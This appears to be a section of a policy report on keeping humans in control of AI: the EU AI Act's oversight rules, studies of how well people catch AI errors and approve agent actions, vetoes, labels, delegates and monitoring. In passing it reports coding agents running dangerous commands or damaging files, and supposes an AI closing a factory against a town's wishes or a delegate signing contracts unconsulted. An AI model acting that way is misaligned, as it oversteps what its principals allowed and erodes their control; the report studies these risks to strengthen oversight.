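In most of the cases so far, people kept a deciding role because someone chose to let them. X could allow AI to rate notes at any time, and Wikipedia's editors could lift their ban on AI-written text. Laws can require a human role, and a group can write one into its own rules, but in either case the person may no longer affect the outcome.

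### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone, such as AI for hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. Others are part of products that already have to meet safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

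- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

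The design duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Support could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the article sets no minimum.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

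| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if its design has not changed |

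The first of these dates was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. A private employer could buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as nobody significantly changed the design. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

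Article 14 does not require a person to make each decision or specify how many errors overseers must catch. Much will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively". Most of the groups in the earlier cases, such as fact-checkers, forecasters and programmers, probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

### Do overseers catch errors?

The law assumes that a person with the power to override an AI will use it when the AI is wrong. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), from the European Commission and a Spanish university, tested this assumption in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and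 some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Yet professionals with AI often overrode it. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. An inspector who counted only how often they overrode the AI might have thought oversight was working well. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

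People who supervise AI agents face a different problem, because they may have to approve hundreds of actions a day. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

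Human review would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. The checker alone caught 937 of the 1,053, and testers blocked only six commands that it allowed, so the two together would have caught 943.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

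Overseers were more careful in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where people who reviewed an agent's actions one at a time approved 40.3% of those that overreached and blocked the rest. Each person saw seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one. People may watch more closely when problems are common, so a more reliable AI may be harder to supervise.

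Motivation probably matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so error rates in real workplaces could be higher or lower.

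### Meaningful human control

If approving decisions is not enough to give people control, what would be? The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in 2018. They borrowed the term "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons, where a soldier might press a button without knowing what the weapon will hit. *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out their two conditions:

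- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or works with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does, and its behaviour can be traced to that understanding.

Suppose an AI flags welfare claimants to have their payments suspended, and a caseworker approves 300 suspensions a day. To test tracking, the office could check whether the outcome changes when a claimant missed an appointment because of a hospital stay. To test tracing, it could ask whether anyone, including the designers, understands both why the AI flags people and what a suspension does to a family. The caseworker's approval doesn't satisfy either condition by itself. An office without a caseworker could satisfy both if the AI took reasons like the hospital stay into account and a manager understood how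 it worked.

Tracking resembles human influence, because both depend on whether the outcome would change if people's reasons changed. But tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that responds to every reason to brake or merge but ignores the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. More fundamentally, the paper also objects that if the system should respond to whatever would make the world better, the tracking condition no longer connects it to any particular person. An AI that closed a factory because this did the most good overall could meet the condition even if everyone in the town objected.

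The tracing condition can also be too easy to satisfy. One well-informed engineer at an AI company might satisfy it for millions of decisions, and the people affected might have no way to reach that engineer. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) interprets the condition more strictly, requiring every action to be traceable to relevant people and their moral judgments.

### Human-paced checkpoints

A checkpoint makes AI wait for a person before continuing, so AI members of a group can't settle a question among themselves before a person has looked at it. The person might approve each action, approve a plan, or control what passes between a group of AI agents and everyone else. Hemmatian and colleagues expect this last role, the human gatekeeper, to become central in hybrid groups.

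How often people reject an AI agent's requests seems to depend heavily on what they are asked to approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it presents. A plan describes what the agent will do, which may be hard to tell from a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, a script that looks routine but could contain anything. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid constant requests.

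Fewer checkpoints can also save the supervisor time. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, its supervisor spends 100 minutes on them. Reviewing three plans for ten minutes each would take half an hour, and each plan would probably get more thought. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, so that people decide individual cases only when a case exceeds a certain value or affects a vulnerable group.

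Two other ways to save time look less promising. One is to write rules in advance for what an agent may do. In an early sample from the experiment on overreaching agents, such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, but only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The other is to check only some of the AI's decisions. In a simulation of AI shopping agents, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) found that harm from manipulation by platforms and sellers fell by 59% when customers ignored half of the AI's recommendations and chose the best product themselves. When they ignored 10% to 20%, which may be more realistic, harm fell by only 9% to 20%.

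Competition will probably lead companies to drop frequent checkpoints for human approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checks the default for most of its coding customers. It reported that business users who adopted them completed about 25% more pull requests. A competitor that kept asking for approval would seem slower and, by Anthropic's figures, less safe. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Companies could keep a few checkpoints on important decisions even without a law, because preventing one disaster can be worth many delays.

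### A veto or a minimum weight

Suppose nine people, each right 60% of the time, vote with an AI that is right 99% of the time. If votes are weighted to make the group as accurate as possible, the AI outvotes all nine people together. A veto would restore some of their influence. If enough people opposed the AI's answer to a yes-or-no question, the group would adopt the opposite answer.

If the veto needs seven votes, the people will sometimes use it wrongly. When the AI is right, at least seven of the nine oppose it 2.5% of the time. When it is wrong, at least seven oppose it 23.2% of the time. The group's accuracy is therefore

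0.99 × (1 − 0.025) + 0.01 × 0.232 = 96.8%.

The table gives the group's accuracy under different vetoes if the AI turns out to be less accurate than expected.

| AI's true accuracy | No veto | All nine must oppose | Eight must oppose | Seven must oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 82.6% |

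If an AI is 99% accurate, a veto that needs all nine people to agree lowers accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points, but they would use it only about once in 2,800 decisions. A veto that needs seven people changes 2.7% of decisions, and about nine in ten of those changes make the answer worse. This veto raises accuracy only if the AI is actually right less than about 90% of the time.

The veto therefore protects against misjudging the AI, and how much accuracy it sacrifices depends on how many people it needs. Suppose the group knows that the AI is either 99% or 80% accurate, but not which. The seven-person veto lowers accuracy by 2.2 points if the AI is 99% accurate and raises it by 2.6 points if the AI is 80% accurate, so it improves average accuracy only if the chance of the less accurate AI is above 46%. The unanimous veto does so if that chance is above 8%. The seven-person veto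 looks more useful as protection against complete failure. If the AI did no better than a coin toss on some new kind of case, this veto would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%.

A minimum weight for people can work the same way. The optimal weight for a 99% accurate AI is 4.6. Capping it at 2.0, the optimal weight for an 88% accurate AI, would let any seven of these nine people overrule the AI.

Both designs assume that each person's errors are independent of the other people's and the AI's. If all nine people ask the same AI for advice before they vote, they will rarely oppose it when it is wrong. A group could reduce the harm from mistaken vetoes by sending vetoed cases to a slower, more careful review instead of reversing the AI's answer.

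A seven-person veto would be hard to sustain under competition, because the group would make more than three times as many mistakes as one that always followed the 99% accurate AI. A unanimous veto could survive because it barely reduces accuracy, but it also gives people almost no influence. Human-only rating on Community Notes is easier to defend, because the system is meant to find agreement between people with different views. A veto on questions about goals is also easier to defend, because those questions have no correct answer and so the veto doesn't reduce accuracy.

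### Proof that a participant is human

A veto for people is of little use if anyone can create AI accounts that pass for people. If 1,000 residents vote online and one campaigner adds 600 AI accounts, the campaigner controls 37.5% of the votes. A proof-of-personhood system would prevent this by giving each person a single credential, for example after checking an identity document, scanning an iris or asking existing members to vouch for them. With suitable cryptography, people could prove that they hold a credential without revealing their names.

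The credential shows that a person holds the account, but not that the person formed the opinion. A forecaster who submits an AI's probability unchanged would pass, and so would someone who rented their credential to a campaigner. The checks also create risks. People without documents may be shut out, nobody can replace an iris after a data leak, and whoever issues credentials gains the power to exclude people.

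Whether such checks survive competition probably depends on what the group produces. They put off newcomers, so a site without them may grow faster at first. But a petition or public vote is pointless if nobody believes that humans took part, so its organisers have a reason to pay for checks. The operators of a programming site whose users only want working answers have less reason to check who wrote them.

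### Labels for AI members

Labels let people decide how much to trust an AI member. The EU already requires disclosure for some systems. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, including those on telling people that they are dealing with AI, have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that already sold systems for generating text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a further rule on marking AI-generated content.

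Labels do not always make people more critical. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI. But in the experiment described by Yasseri and colleagues, bots became worse at encouraging cooperation once participants knew they were bots. A label can therefore reduce an AI's harmful influence or its helpful influence, depending on what people already think of AI.

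Labels on AI members would be more useful if they named the underlying model, so that a group could count copies of one model as a single voter. But these labels do not identify people who repeat what an AI told them.

Labels that identify AI take little effort, so most groups could keep them. But if an AI persuades people better when they think it is human, its operator gains by leaving the label off. In that case, a legal duty on every operator is more useful than a voluntary rule, though small or anonymous operators may ignore the duty.

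### AI that represents its user

Checkpoints and vetoes slow a group to human speed, while an AI delegate lets its owner take part at the AI's speed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing delegates that represent people faithfully and cope better with the competition that leads AI to replace people.

Delegates can still fail by sharing a bias, and owners on Habermolt rarely corrected what their delegates had written. Even faithful delegates could leave people with unequal influence. Irwin and colleagues discuss "agentic inequality", differences in whether people have AI agents, how many they can run and how good those agents are. A tenant with one free assistant might have to negotiate with a landlord who runs a hundred better ones. A city could give every resident the same good delegate, but those delegates would all share any bias.

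Delegates should survive competition better than any other design here, because a group that uses them gives up little speed. Owners' control over their delegates may hold up less well. Suppose two people bid for the same flat. One has told her delegate to consult her before each offer, and the other lets his close the deal alone. His delegate may sign the contract while hers is waiting for a reply. Over time, people would learn to give their delegates more freedom and fewer instructions.

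### Regular human practice

People can correct an AI only if they still know how to do the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI weakens the skills it requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They also warn that because companies train AI on human feedback, training may reinforce bad actions that tired supervisors approve.

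Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses to the software and preserving people's professional skills. One way to preserve skills is to have people handle some cases without AI. The evidence that skills decline, such as the study of Polish endoscopists, is stronger than the evidence that any of these remedies prevents that decline.

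If an AI is right 99% of the time and a person 90%, having people decide 5% of cases alone for practice lowers overall accuracy by 0.45 percentage points. Having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's would avoid this loss, though it would take them time.

Competition is a serious threat to this design because companies pay for the practice every week but benefit only when the AI fails or becomes unavailable. A company that skips practice may look more efficient for years. Aviation deals with a similar problem by requiring airline pilots to train regularly for emergencies in simulators. Because the rule covers all airlines, none can cut its fares by dropping the training. Medical regulators could make similar practice a condition of keeping a licence.

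### Monitoring influence

In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader observes that a signature on a decision shows who was accountable but not who shaped it. Bader recommends that companies record what AI ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default.

Such records describe what AI did, but measuring influence also requires tests of what would have happened otherwise. One test is to plant known errors among correct outputs, then count the errors a reviewer misses and the correct outputs she blocks. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer blocks eight of those ten along with 99 correct ones. She catches most of the errors, but 99 of her 107 interventions do harm. A second reviewer who blocks five wrong outputs and five correct ones misses more errors but does far less harm.

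A council that uses an AI mediator could test whether a group's wishes affected the outcome by rerunning the consultation without that group's comments and checking whether the final statement changes. If it barely changes, the group probably had little influence, unless others made the same points. Nobody can rerun a meeting of human officials this way, so AI could make this kind of influence easier to measure.

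For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They say it is an open question where the critical thresholds lie. Any such measure can also become a target. If a regulator required overseers to reject 5% of an AI's recommendations, managers could meet the quota by rejecting recommendations arbitrarily.

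Most groups can afford to monitor human influence even when they face competition. But monitoring alone does not protect that influence. A company that finds its human reviewers have no influence may prefer to dismiss them or keep the result private. Rules requiring companies to publish these results would give outsiders a chance to respond.

### Remedies for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues combine several of these designs with broader remedies, which they divide into four groups: measuring the loss of human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole social systems with human interests.

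Their limits on AI include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets or trading in some markets, and taxes on AI revenue that would pay for human participation. They expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit gives up, the more reason companies have to evade it. Countries that accept limits may also fall behind those that don't, so the largest economies might be those where people have the least influence.

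Irwin and colleagues point out that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital, so a company can currently save tax by replacing an employee with AI. Taxing the two equally would remove that incentive, and one option they list is to reform payroll taxes. Like a token tax, though, this would do little to protect workers whose work AI can do far more cheaply.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural change. If AI had already changed what voters wanted, faster voting would turn those wishes into law sooner.

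A remedy in one part of society can also create dependence in another. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would protect living standards, but people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on their work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole system of people, institutions and AI serving human interests. This research aim does not yet have a worked-out design. In their own summary, they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

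Rules that bind all competitors could protect the costlier designs, but governments face competition too. Article 14 will apply to every company that sells a new high-risk system in the EU, wherever it is based, so no company can gain an advantage there by leaving out oversight. But the EU postponed the article, partly because compliance had turned out to be a heavier burden on companies than expected.
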